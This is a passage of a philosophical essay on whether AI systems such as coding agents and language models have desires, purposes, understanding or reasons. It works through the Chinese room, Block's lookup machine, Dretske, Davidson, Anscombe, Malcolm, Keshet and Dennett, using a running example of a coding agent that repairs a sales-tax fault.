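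According to interpretationism, a system has desires if its behaviour is complex enough that beliefs and desires explain it best. On this view, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Coding agents seem to be good candidates. They change their approach after a failed test, divide a task into parts, and often write out a plan and follow it. It is natural to say that such an agent believes the fault is in a certain file and wants to satisfy the user. On the rival view, representationalism, the agent also needs internal states that play the right part in producing its behaviour. Signs of planning inside a network would be relevant to whether it has such states.

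Goldstein and Levinstein also cite an experiment in which language models played the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the division. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. One model made higher offers as the proposer after it had played the responder, while a newer model's offers stayed the same. Goldstein and Levinstein think results like these suggest, though not decisively, that models can plan around other players. The higher offers could also mean that earlier text in the conversation changes what the model does for no good reason, which would count against its having stable desires.

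Goldstein and Levinstein mention several difficulties for the view that coding agents have desires. One is that a user's prompt sets the agent's goal. This doesn't seem decisive, since a hired programmer also gets her task from someone else and still pursues it herself. Another is that agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones. But someone who will remember nothing tomorrow can still be trying to cook dinner tonight, and developers can give an agent stored notes to read. A third is Millière's argument that current training produces only shallow tendencies, which depend heavily on the wording of the prompt.

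This last point is close to what they consider potentially the most serious threat, instability. A small change in how someone phrases a question can make a language model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see the model as taking various means to a single end. They suggest that each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own desires. This would be enough for our purposes, because the coding agent needs to want the fault fixed only until the job is done, though it has to want the same thing throughout. We could test this by wording the request in twenty ways and then blocking the easiest repair, to see whether the agent keeps looking for another way to correct the tax.

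Another suggestion is that the outputs vary because the model has a stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user. This is harder to test, since almost any answer might please somebody. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that it remains open whether language models have the required dispositions.

The thermostat and the loan classifier clearly fail this condition. Saying that the thermostat wants the room at 19 degrees and believes it is at 17 adds nothing to what we know from the metal strip.

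### Having something at stake

Even if a coding agent passed all these tests, success or failure might make no difference to it. Some philosophers think that having a purpose of one's own requires having something to lose.

In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant contrasted a watch with a living thing. One wheel in a watch moves another, but no wheel produces another. A watch also doesn't replace its missing parts, repair itself or make other watches. A tree does all of these things. Its leaves depend on the trunk and also keep it alive, and it grows by turning what it absorbs into more of itself. The parts of the watch serve one another only because a watchmaker arranged them, whereas the parts of the tree produce and maintain one another. Kant thought we have to judge trees as if they had purposes in order to make sense of them, but he didn't claim to know that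 they really do.

John Haugeland put the complaint more bluntly in *Understanding Natural Language* (1979), writing that computers "don't give a damn". One of his examples is a fable about a farmer whose son dies of a snake bite. The farmer cuts off the snake's tail, and the snake attacks his animals. When the farmer offers to make peace, the snake answers that neither of them will ever forget his own loss. Readers understand this answer because they too have things they could lose.

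Barandiaran and Almendros's *Transforming Agency* (2024) turns this line of thought into three conditions for autonomous agency. The system has to produce or sustain itself, and so separate itself from its surroundings. This process has to give it norms of its own. And the system has to be the source of its interactions with its surroundings and regulate them by those norms. Their example is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. It makes its own membrane and internal chemicals, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad, and it changes its movements accordingly. A hospital patient whom a nurse is washing benefits by his own norms, but he isn't acting, because the nurse is the source of the interaction.

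Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models fail the first two conditions and meet the third only in part. People keep the model running, and its own activity doesn't produce or sustain it. It is even hard to say whether the system is the text being processed, the network's operations or the hardware. Answering badly doesn't threaten the model's existence, and its standards of success come from a measure of error that engineers chose. Finally, it does nothing until a prompt arrives. They concede that an agent loop makes the model more of a source of what happens, because it can write text that changes its own later inputs. The thermostat and the loan classifier fail the first two conditions in the same way, and neither can rewrite its own instructions.

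Part of their evidence is weak for coding agents. They say that language models don't notice their own mistakes unless someone prompts them to look. But a coding agent receives a failed test as input and changes its repair without the shop owner saying anything. Their main argument doesn't depend on this evidence, because the agent isn't keeping itself in existence by correcting its mistakes, however well it does so.

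The obvious objection is that a purpose need not serve the survival of whoever has it. A hunger striker may die for a political cause, and someone who writes a will plans for events she will not live to see. Both clearly have purposes of their own. Barandiaran and Almendros could answer that survival in their sense needn't be biological. They think people also sustain a mental identity made up of habits, interests and plans, and the hunger striker may be preserving that identity even if he dies.

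This answer works for the hunger striker, but it is less convincing for small purposes. Someone who picks up a crossword at the dentist's has the purpose of finishing it, and no part of her identity seems to depend on whether she does. Barandiaran and Almendros can still say that only living beings with an identity have purposes, since she is one. But then they need to explain why she must be alive and have an identity to have a purpose that serves neither her survival nor her identity.

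Suppose a coding agent had to keep itself going by paying for its computing with what it earned from repairs, and its operators would delete it if the money ran out. It would depend on its own success, though it still wouldn't build its own parts as the bacterium does. It isn't clear that the sales tax would be any more its own concern. If anything, the repair would look like a mere means of staying switched on, whereas some people fix things because they want them fixed.

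van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, deliberately avoid making life or consciousness a condition of agency. For them, something is an agent if things can be up to it, and what it does must reflect what it has learned and experienced as an individual. It can be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. They doubt that single-celled organisms qualify, since the way these respond to light, for example, seems to depend entirely on their kind. So a bacterium, the model case for Barandiaran and Almendros, would probably not count as an agent at all. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also conclude that the language models of 2024 were not yet agents, but they think that additional components might make them so.

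### What we could say about the coding agent

Suppose the coding agent has just changed a line for the second time, after a failed test. If correction by feedback is enough for a purpose, we can say that the agent is working towards a passing test in the same sense that a torpedo is heading for a ship. If Butlin is right, and developers trained the agent on whole repair jobs, we can also explain why it opened the file by saying that it did so to get the test to pass. However, its goal is whatever training rewarded, which may not be a correct tax bill.

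To say that the agent wants the fault fixed, we would need evidence that it keeps to this aim when the wording or the obstacles change. Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence so far doesn't settle whether it does. Barandiaran and Almendros would deny that the agent has a purpose of its own. They would say that it carries out a task whose structure comes from texts that people wrote for their own purposes.

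Their condition seems too strict as a test of whether a system itself pursues an end, because the woman with the crossword pursues one with little at stake. Butlin's condition comes closer, and some coding agents probably meet it. But an agent can meet it and be no worse off when the repair fails, while the shop owner has to refund her customers.

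## Arguments that following rules on symbols is not understanding

A machine could have a goal and still not understand any of the symbols it handles. Critics often say that a computer only moves symbols around by rules, and the most familiar machine of this kind is a pocket calculator. Hauser and Rapaport (2005), in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, disagree over an argument that such a machine thinks. Larry Hauser, a philosopher, gives the argument, in which Cal is his own calculator:

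1. Calculating is thinking.
2. Cal calculates.
3. Therefore Cal thinks.

Both premises look obvious. A child who works out 7 × 8 in her head is thinking, and people say calculators multiply. Someone who rejects the conclusion will probably say that Cal doesn't really calculate, because it lacks something real calculation requires.

Perhaps Cal doesn't think because, unlike a person multiplying, it has no conscious experience. Hauser replies that none of us can check what it feels like to be someone else, so if we used consciousness to decide who thinks, we would have to doubt that other people think, and we don't. But Hauser overlooks that we have some reason to believe other people are conscious, since they have brains like ours and grew up much as we did. We have no such reason to believe that Cal is conscious.

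People also complain that computers lack autonomy because they do only what we tell them. Hauser asks how we know that we are any freer. Introspection could tell each of us only about ourselves, and if it doesn't count, we may not know even that. William Rapaport, a computer scientist who otherwise disagrees with Hauser, adds that calculators do things nobody deliberately built in. On many of them, you can raise a number to a power by pressing × and then = repeatedly, though the manual often doesn't mention it.

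Another objection is that Cal's numerals are about numbers only for us, so their intentionality is derived. Hauser thinks Searle's version amounts to the objection about consciousness, because Searle seems to allow no outward sign that symbols mean something to a machine. Hauser takes Fred Dretske's version more seriously.

A final objection is that Cal can do only one thing that resembles thinking, whereas a mind has many connected abilities. Hauser imagines programming his laptop, Sparky, to do arithmetic by Cal's procedure. It would be odd to say that Sparky calculates and Cal doesn't just because Sparky can also run other programs. Anyone who makes this objection also has to explain which other abilities a calculator would need, and why.

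Rapaport replies that the argument works only in a weak sense of "thinking". If thinking means having at least one mental ability, then Cal thinks, but this is no more exciting than the claim that a thermostat has beliefs. In a stronger sense, thinking requires most of the mental abilities people have, roughly enough to pass for a person in conversation. Cal doesn't think in that sense, because it can't set itself problems or interpret its own answers, and it doesn't know what adding is. Hauser objects that this is only a difference of degree. Lake Michigan contains more water than a glass does, but both contain water in the same sense.

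Hauser may be right that Cal's multiplication can be called "thinking", but calling it that doesn't give Cal any of the abilities on Rapaport's list. Those abilities are the ones that matter for understanding what an output is for.

### A test from the brain

Hauser relies throughout on the rule that no standard for thinking is acceptable if people would fail it. We can make the rule stricter by applying it to a person's neurons. Suppose a woman is reading a letter in Chinese, and a scientist describes her brain neuron by neuron. Each neuron receives chemical signals from others and fires if their combined effect is strong enough. The description accounts for every firing without mentioning letters or meanings. The woman understands her letter, so any argument implying that this brain lacks understanding must contain a mistake, though an argument that passes this test may still be wrong.

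The objection from autonomy fails because each neuron does only what its chemistry and inputs make it do. The objection from unity passes because the neurons work together in ways that let her read, count and remember. The objection from consciousness passes only if the objector has reason to think that neurons produce consciousness and Cal's chip doesn't.

### Games with meaningless pieces

Haugeland calls calculators and computers automatic formal systems. A formal system is a kind of game, defined by its tokens, their starting position and the moves its rules allow. In peg solitaire, the tokens are 32 pegs, which start in every hole of a 33-hole board except the middle one. The only move is to jump one peg over its neighbour into an empty hole and remove the neighbour. The player tries to finish with a single peg in the middle.

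The colour and weight of the pegs don't affect which moves are legal, and neither does anything outside the game. A peg is either definitely in a hole or definitely not, and a player can always check a move in a finite number of steps. Haugeland also describes a game with two baskets and 33 dominoes. It looks nothing like peg solitaire but is formally the same game, because each domino corresponds to a hole and switching three dominoes between the baskets corresponds to a jump.

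Algebra is a formal system too. One of its rules lets you delete the same addend from both sides of an equation, which turns *x* + 3 = 7 + 3 into *x* = 7. To apply the rule, you only have to see that both sides end in the same marks. You needn't know whether *x* is somebody's age or the price of a hat. The rules never lead from true equations to false ones, even when someone follows them blindly. As Haugeland puts it, "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself". A computer is a device that carries out such steps automatically.

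This argument applies to a neural network running on an ordinary computer, since its multiplications and additions are moves in a formal system. If such moves are never enough for understanding, training can't make the network understand, because training only changes the numbers being multiplied and added.

Haugeland distinguishes two ways of arguing that machines like this can't understand. One is to claim that they will never behave well enough. The other, which he calls the "hollow shell" strategy, is to claim that however well they behave, they lack something else that understanding requires. He compares this to saying that no drink made from coal tar would be wine, whatever it tasted like.

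### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that following rules on symbols is not understanding comes from Searle (1980). *Minds, brains, and programs* discusses some programs from Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets a burnt one and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, a program might answer that he didn't, although the story doesn't say so. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle does not object to using such programs to study the mind, but he rejects the claim that the right program would literally give a computer understanding.

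Searle imagines himself in a locked room, doing the program's work by hand. People pass him Chinese stories and Chinese questions about them. He knows no Chinese, but an English rulebook tells him which characters to pass out in response to which others, and he recognises the characters only by their shapes. To the people outside, his answers look like a native speaker's. They also ask him questions in English, and he understands those. The argument goes roughly like this:

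1. The man carries out every step of the program.
2. He doesn't understand Chinese.
3. If carrying out the program were enough for understanding Chinese, he would understand it.
4. Therefore carrying out the program isn't enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle says his argument doesn't depend on the details of the Yale programs and applies to any computer simulation of human mental life.

Premise 1 describes an enormous job. A language model with ten billion weights does roughly ten billion multiplications for each token it produces. At one multiplication per second, the man would need more than 300 years to produce a single token. But slowness alone doesn't seem to rule out understanding. Rapaport has argued against premise 2, but most of the dispute is about premise 3.

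According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

This rejoinder assumes that if something inside a man understands Chinese, then he does. Haugeland gives a reason to doubt this by pointing out that a single object can be several machines at once. A computer's hardware may run a program that imitates a second machine, and the second machine may play chess although the hardware, described as hardware, only switches voltages. A man who had memorised the rulebook might likewise be running a second mind that understood Chinese, even though he would honestly say no if we asked him in English whether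 he understood it. Searle considers something like this and replies that the Chinese part of the man would still have only squiggles, while the English part knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. But this reply assumes that the Chinese part has only squiggles, which the story was supposed to establish.

The robot reply puts the room inside a robot. Some of the symbols now come from a camera, and others move the robot's arms and legs. Searle, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that he would still understand nothing "except the rules for symbol manipulation". He adds that anyone who makes this reply concedes that manipulating symbols isn't enough, because they have added causal relations to the outside world. This is a fair point against people who think the program alone is enough, but someone who thinks a suitably connected machine could understand can agree with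 it.

The woman in Shanghai causes more trouble for premise 3, because she understands Chinese though none of her neurons does. In a comment published with Searle's article, Haugeland imagined a demon who runs around inside a woman's brain passing signals from neuron to neuron. She understands what she says, even if the demon doesn't. Searle accepted this, reasoning that her neurons would keep their causal powers and the demon would only be helping them. So if whoever does the work doesn't understand, that doesn't settle whether the whole does, unless the woman differs from the room in some other relevant way.

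Searle thinks brains differ from computers in what they can cause. He takes it as an empirical fact that certain brain processes are enough to produce intentionality, and he thinks that simulating those processes would no more produce it than a simulated rainstorm would make us wet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, his wider target is functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, regardless of whether neurons or transistors play it. The claim about causal powers lets Searle exempt the brain from his argument against computers. But the argument then depends mainly on the claim that computers lack the brain's powers, rather than on the room, and Searle doesn't say what these powers are or how we could tell that transistors don't have them.

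### Whether computers even compute

In the Chinese room argument, Searle accepted that a computer follows a program. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he denied that anything does so intrinsically. He argued that the voltages in a chip count as 1s and 0s only because people interpret them that way, so computation is observer-relative, as being a screwdriver is. He even suggested that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in its molecules' movements must have the program's structure.

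The wall is easy to exclude, because a program also determines what would happen if the input were different. Pressing 8 on a calculator instead of 7 produces different voltages, but nothing you do to a wall will make it delete a sentence. Searle accepted that a stricter definition could exclude walls, but he thought the voltages would still count as symbols only if an observer treated them that way.

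That may be true, since we choose to call a voltage "1". But we don't choose how the voltages depend on one another, and this dependence is what matters to a functionalist. Searle's argument doesn't apply to the brain because he never thought that brains understand by computing. By the same reasoning, though, a computer might understand because of what its parts do to one another, whether or not anyone calls this computation.

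### Symbols and the things they stand for

In *Machines and the Mental* (1985), Fred Dretske was more definite about what computers lack. He requires that at least some of a machine's symbols be actual signs of the conditions they stand for. As Hauser explains it, a person's word "dog" means dogs because seeing or hearing a dog can bring the word to her mind. A computer can store the rule that every dog is an animal, but no dog has ever made it produce the symbol "dog".

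This argument easily passes the brain test, because if the scientist in Shanghai continues her description outwards from the neurons, she will reach eyes and ears, and eventually dogs. A robot with a camera might be connected to dogs in a similar way.

Hauser thinks Dretske's requirement excludes too many people. Somebody blind from birth can know that fire engines are red and that red is a colour. Helen Keller could neither see nor hear, yet it would be absurd to say that most of the words in her books meant nothing to her. Rapaport points out that Keller had causal links to things through touch. Her case therefore shows that a person doesn't need a separate link for every word, but not that a person could do without any links. Hauser allows that a few may be necessary.

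Numbers are harder for Dretske, because nobody can see or touch the number two. He could say that someone means two by "2" if she can use the numeral to count things. But a person with no sensations from outside could still count her breaths, and Hauser suggests that Cal could count key presses. Rapaport replies that Cal can't count them. He thinks a better case for Cal is that its wiring links the numerals on its buttons and display to internal states that serve as numbers, but he admits that these states may just be more numerals.

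The coding agent has some of the links Dretske wanted, because a failed test affects what it writes about the failure. It has no such link to the customers who paid too much tax. It works from the shop owner's request and text that people wrote about customers, so the causal path from any actual customer to the agent is long and indirect.

### The machine with every answer written down

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argues that whether behavior is intelligent depends on what happens between input and output. He imagines a machine that could pass for a person in an hour of typed conversation. Its programmers have written out every sensible conversation that would fit into an hour. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. After the judge's next remark, it finds a conversation that begins with all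 three lines so far, and so on. Its replies are as sensible as a person's, but all the intelligence in them comes from the programmers.

Rapaport mentions a much smaller version of this machine, a piece of cardboard with "2 + 3 =" on one side and "5" on the other, which he attributes to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. He is tempted to say that the card doesn't think even in the weak sense, because it doesn't run a program. Block's machine does run one, but the program does little more than look up a stored reply and output it.

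Nobody could build Block's machine. If the judge could choose among 1,000 remarks at each turn, a conversation of 20 turns would need 10⁶⁰ branches, and Haugeland notes that fewer than 10¹⁸ seconds have passed since the universe began. But Block only needs the machine to be possible in principle. He wants to show that intelligence depends on how a system arrives at its answers as well as on whether they are sensible.

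Block's objection applies to a program that stores a finished reply for every conversation, but not to computers in general, because a program could work out its answers instead. It also doesn't apply to the brain, whose neurons take part in many different answers. Of all these arguments, Block's seems to me the most useful.

This argument is about a specific defect, looking up stored answers, that we could check for inside a machine. A language model has far too few weights to store every conversation, but it might still look up many of its answers piece by piece, and we could learn how often only by taking measurements inside it.

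### Whether a language model's words mean anything

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue from the premises that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

They support the first premise with sentences like "A bat is stuck in the window". Suppose Sita says this because she mistakes a piece of sports equipment in the window for an animal. Everyone else can see what it is, so her listeners will naturally assume that she means the equipment. Yet most people would judge her statement false, so her intention seems to determine what "bat" meant.

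Such intentions needn't be deliberate. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a speaker has implicit beliefs about her words if she has internal states that correspond to the words and model what they stand for. She has an implicit intention if such states explain what she says. They give several reasons for thinking that language models have neither:

- Software cuts the text into tokens for efficiency, and the pieces often aren't units of meaning.
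- The token "bat" gets the same number, and so the same vector (list of numbers), for the animal and the equipment.
- The same kind of network can learn from images or proteins, so it has no way of knowing that its numbers encode language.
- Training rewards only the prediction of tokens, so any beliefs the model has are about which tokens go together.

Most of these reasons would count against the brain as well. The word "bat" makes the same vibrations in Sita's ear whichever kind of bat the speaker means, and the inner ear separates sounds by frequency, not by meaning. The signals that reach a neuron further in don't indicate whether they began in the ear or the eye. Sita can still tell which bat someone means because later stages of processing use the rest of the sentence. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, do this too. They start with the same vector for "bat" every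 time, but each layer then changes it according to the surrounding words, so the claim about the shared vector is true only of the first step. By Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own definition, whether a model has implicit intentions depends on what its internal states correspond to, and how software splits up the text can't settle that.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a model's words inherit their meaning from the people who wrote its training text. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful even though the copier has no intentions, but they argue that a copier preserves the meaning of the original, while a language model is sensitive only to statistics. They imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, training on them would produce the same model.

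The texts probably could not have the same statistics. People often write "dogs bark" because dogs do bark. If "dogs" meant clouds and "bark" meant whistle, they would have little reason to write the sentence. Similarly, reassigning the meanings of the fifteen symbols in Haugeland's machine usually turned its equations into nonsense. The statistics of a language depend partly on what its words mean, so a model that is sensitive to the statistics may be indirectly sensitive to meaning.

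Hattiangadi and Schoubye also explain why a chatbot's answers seem meaningful. If an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell out a sentence, we could read it only by pretending that somebody had written it. They think we treat a chatbot's answers the same way. However, an ant would spell out a true sentence only by a fluke, whereas a chatbot answers thousands of questions correctly when we read its words as English. This needs an explanation, and the model's dependence on meaningful text is an obvious candidate.

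### Arguing from what a machine lacks

Cappelen and Dever think that arguments of this kind start in the wrong place. Their own argument starts from the observation that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. They then connect this to other mental states. Anything that reliably answers questions about a topic, they argue, knows something about it, and anything that knows things has beliefs. Answering is also an action, and actions involve intentions and goals. They conclude that ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals.

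Opponents usually object that ChatGPT lacks something that understanding requires. Cappelen and Dever sometimes reply that people lack it too. In response to the complaint that a model has only derived intentionality, they give the example of someone who learns from a sentence that quarks come in three colours. Her thought gets its content from the language, but it is still her thought. They recommend checking whether every objection to machines would also exclude some people.

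At other times Cappelen and Dever accept the requirement and argue that ChatGPT meets it. Suppose Smith has signed a confession to shooting Jones, and someone objects that the murderer must have owned a gun, but most people in the area don't. The sensible conclusion is that Smith owned a gun. Similarly, they argue that if a machine can answer questions only when its words have some connection to the world, then ChatGPT's words have that connection, because it does answer questions.

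This works only if the observation is very strong evidence. Cappelen and Dever appeal to billions of conversations, which they think outweigh anyone's reaction to the Chinese room thought experiment. They say that such thought experiments show at most that our evidence could mislead us. A man standing over a corpse with a knife could be innocent, but that possibility alone doesn't make us doubt his guilt.

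People learned to recognise minds by dealing with other people and with animals. Engineers trained language models on what people wrote, so we should expect a model to produce many of the usual signs of understanding whether or not it understands. Having more conversations with it doesn't remove this doubt, because the doubt applies to each one.

Cappelen and Dever's view passes the brain test, since they would never reject the observation that the woman understands her letter because of a description of neurons. But even if they are right about ChatGPT, none of their connections leads from answering a question to knowing why someone asked it. A railway clerk who says that the Leeds train leaves from platform four has understood the question, but he may not know why the traveller is going to Leeds.

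## Whether a mechanism can act for reasons

The railway clerk may not know why the traveller is going to Leeds, but he presumably has a reason of his own for answering her, such as wanting to help. It is less clear whether a machine that does the right thing ever does it for a reason.

Suppose the coding agent has changed the line that charged sales tax twice. It runs the tests before it commits the change (records it in the program's permanent history). A careful programmer would do the same, because the repair might break the checkout page, and it is better to find out before committing. So there is a good normative reason to run the tests first, and the agent acted in accordance with it.

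Many programmers also install a short script that runs the tests whenever anyone tries to commit a change. The script does this more reliably than most people, but nobody thinks it does so for a reason. It would start the same test program even if someone had deleted every test. To tell whether the coding agent is different, we need to know what acting for a reason involves, and whether something can do it when ordinary causes fully explain its behaviour.

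### The question "Why?"

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. In this sense, a positive answer "gives a reason for acting" (quoted in O'Brien, *Actions and questions*). O'Brien calls the approach "strikingly social", and it does begin with a question people ask one another.

If you ask a woman why she is humming during a concert, she may reject the question by saying that she didn't know she was humming or that she can't help it. She doesn't reject it if she says "no particular reason", because she accepts that she could have had one.

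Anscombe's best-known example is a man working the handle of a pump. He moves his arm to pump water, pumps water to fill the tank of a house, and fills the tank to poison the people who live there. These are four descriptions of one action. Each later description gives his intention, and so answers the question of why he is doing what the previous one describes. If he knew about the poison but cared only about doing his job, the series would stop at filling the tank.

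She also asks whether the man can settle what he intended just by saying so. The same doubt applies to a language model, which will answer "Why?" about almost anything, whether or not the answer describes what produced its behaviour. But we don't have to rely on what the man says. Someone can't do one thing in order to bring about another while accepting that it won't. If the man learns that the pipe to the house is blocked and carries on pumping, he isn't pumping to fill the tank.

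In another of her examples, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the man's list and he picks up margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping. If the detective writes down butter for the margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list. Engineers first train language models to predict text, so when the coding agent writes "I'll run the tests before committing", the sentence might be like either list. Suppose the agent then commits without testing. If it goes back and runs the tests, the sentence is working like the shopper's list. If it only writes a new sentence that fits what happened, the original sentence was more like the detective's list.

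### Having a reason and acting on it

The woman who hoovered at six had good reasons that she didn't act on. In a 1963 essay reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) gives the example of poisoning Charles to save him pain when you also want him out of the way. Both motives are reasons to use the poison, and you could be wrong about which of them made you use it.

Davidson thinks the reason you acted on is the one that caused you to act. He thinks such a reason has two parts, a favourable attitude towards some kind of action and a belief that this action is of that kind. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants the light on and believes the switch will turn it on. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler. Flipping the switch and alerting the prowler are the same action, but his reason explains it when it is described as flipping the switch, not as alerting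 the prowler.

Anscombe held that a motive is not a cause, and many philosophers agreed with her. *Reasons, actions, and the will* credits Davidson with making the causal view dominant again. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he thought it was the only way to explain how we can have many reasons for an action but do it for only one of them.

One objection to treating reasons as causes was that causation requires laws, and no law seems to predict what a threatened person will do. Davidson answers that we can see a rock break a window without knowing a law that predicts which blows break which windows. Some law must cover the event, but it may describe the event in different terms, such as those of physics. Likewise, the laws that cover our actions might refer only to neurons.

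A more serious difficulty is that a reason can cause the intended result by accident. In a case that Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man's desire for this death led to it, but he doesn't seem to have killed the victim intentionally. David Armstrong suggested that the events must at least roughly follow the steps of the man's plan, and here they didn't, because he planned to kill the victim by shooting him.

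This doesn't help when the causal chain goes astray inside the person. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hands slip. His desire and belief caused the very movement that would rid him of the weight, yet he didn't let go for that reason. Davidson despaired of saying how a desire and belief must cause an action for someone to be acting for that reason.

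A machine could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the shop owner wrote "make sure the tests pass", and the word "tests" just made any text about testing more likely. The request would then cause the agent to run the tests, but a request to skip them would have the same effect.

### The man on the ladder

Malcolm (1968), in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, argued that if science could explain our movements completely, reasons would have no work left to do. He imagines a theory of the nervous system that gives sufficient causes for every movement of the human body, except those due to outside forces such as a shove. The theory doesn't mention desires or intentions. Now the wind blows a man's hat onto a roof, and he climbs a ladder to get it back. The argument goes roughly like this:

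1. The man's neural states were enough to produce his movements up the ladder.
2. So he would have moved in the same way even if he hadn't wanted his hat.
3. So he didn't climb the ladder because he wanted his hat.

Philosophers call this an exclusion argument, because one complete explanation seems to exclude any other. Malcolm accepts that it would apply to everything anyone does. He thinks it is true by definition that a man who is set on getting his hat back, and believes he must climb a ladder to get it, will climb unless something prevents or deters him. On this view, if such aims never had any effect, nobody would have them.

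Malcolm imagines a theory that implies nobody acts intentionally. But people state theories intentionally, so anyone who states this one provides a counterexample to it. If the theory were true, that person also couldn't have accepted it for a reason. A man can't truthfully say that he is unconscious, though his wife can say it of him. The theory Malcolm imagines applies to everyone, so nobody could consistently assert it.

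He doesn't conclude that the theory is false, since it seems to be something scientists could confirm. In a postscript he admits that he hasn't proved that the two explanations conflict. Williamson argues in *Mechanism and Rationality* that they do, and defends this view against several rival theories.

Step 2 doesn't follow from step 1. The man's neural states were enough to move him, but we can't infer from this what those states would have been if he hadn't wanted his hat. Presumably they would have been different, and he would have stayed on the ground. Malcolm considers a version of this reply on which the intention is identical with something in the brain, and objects that it makes no sense to look for an intention's location. But the reply needs only the weaker claim that the man's intentions couldn't have been different unless something in his brain had been different too. We can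 believe that inflation never changes unless some prices change, without thinking that inflation has a location.

He also objects that if neural states merely happened to cause both intentions and movements, we could conceive of everybody always doing what they intended not to do. He is right that this is absurd, but the reason may be that a state counts as an intention to climb partly because it tends to produce climbing. A state that always kept people on the ground would then be a different intention.

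The argument is more persuasive when Malcolm describes a small boy running after a ball. Suppose a technician can explain every movement of the boy's legs from his neural states, without regard to where the ball is, or can even control him by changing those states. Malcolm says we would then stop saying that the boy was running to get the ball. But if the technician controls the boy, he may keep running right when the ball rolls left. If she only explains his movements, his neural states still change when he sees the ball roll left, and he turns left, even though her explanation need not mention the ball.

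Whatever its merits, the exclusion argument can't show that a neural network differs from a person, because it was about people to begin with.

### Drawing the next word

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models are not morally responsible for anything. He says that "probabilistic input-output mappings" learned from data fully characterize how they operate, and that reasons do not guide their outputs.

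At each step the network gives every token a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and *T* is a setting called the temperature, the probability of token *i* is

exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) ÷ the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*) over all tokens *j*

Suppose the coding agent has repaired the tax calculation and its next command can begin with only three tokens, "test", "commit" and "read", which have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At 0.5, they are about 87, 12 and 2 per cent, so lowering the temperature makes the top-scoring token more likely. The software then draws a token at random with these probabilities. It can also limit the draw to the few most likely tokens, or always take the top one.

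Keshet is right that a random draw is not a choice. If the draw leads the agent to commit without testing in a quarter of its runs, that doesn't mean it decided to. But the draw doesn't show that the agent lacks reasons. If the software always took the top token, the agent would run the tests every time, and we would still want to know why "test" had the highest score.

The phrase "fully characterize" can't settle whether a mechanism can act for reasons, because it could be true of a brain too. Keshet avoids excluding people by adding conditions. He holds that a morally responsible agent must be able to commit itself to things. Its states must mean something to it, and it must be able to take its actions as its own. A woman who promises to phone her sister knows what would count as breaking the promise, and can admit it if she does. If she knocks over a lamp during an epileptic seizure, her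 movement doesn't express a commitment.

Her brain produced both the phone call and the movement that knocked over the lamp, so being produced by a mechanism doesn't distinguish them. Keshet agrees that physical processes may realize the kind of intentionality he requires, and he says his account allows free actions to have causes. His argument therefore depends on whether language models lack commitment and ownership of their actions.

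He gives several reasons for thinking that they do. One is that the models learn to predict human text and don't sample their own outputs during training. This is true of the first stage of training but not of training by reward. He also says that a model may write that one ought to keep promises and later defend breaking them, without the capacity to reconcile the two. This is better evidence, since someone with a commitment should notice such a conflict, or at least respond when someone else points it out. But people also contradict themselves, so we would need to know how models respond when their contradictions are pointed out.

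Moral responsibility also requires more than acting for a reason. A dog may scratch at the door to get out, but few people think it is blameworthy for the scratches. Even if Keshet is right about responsibility, a coding agent might run the tests for a reason, as the dog does when it scratches.

### Stances, wiring and commitments

Daniel Dennett holds that mechanical explanations and explanations by reasons are compatible because they are different ways of understanding the same thing. He distinguishes three "stances" we can take towards something such as a chess computer. From the physical stance, we would predict its next move from the voltages in its circuits, which is hopeless in practice. From the design stance, we assume that it works as its designers intended and predict its move from the program. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent that wants to win and knows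 the position, so we predict that it will take our undefended queen.

This is a form of interpretationism. Dennett holds that if we can reliably predict a system in this way, and would otherwise find it very hard to predict, then it has beliefs and desires in the same sense that we do.

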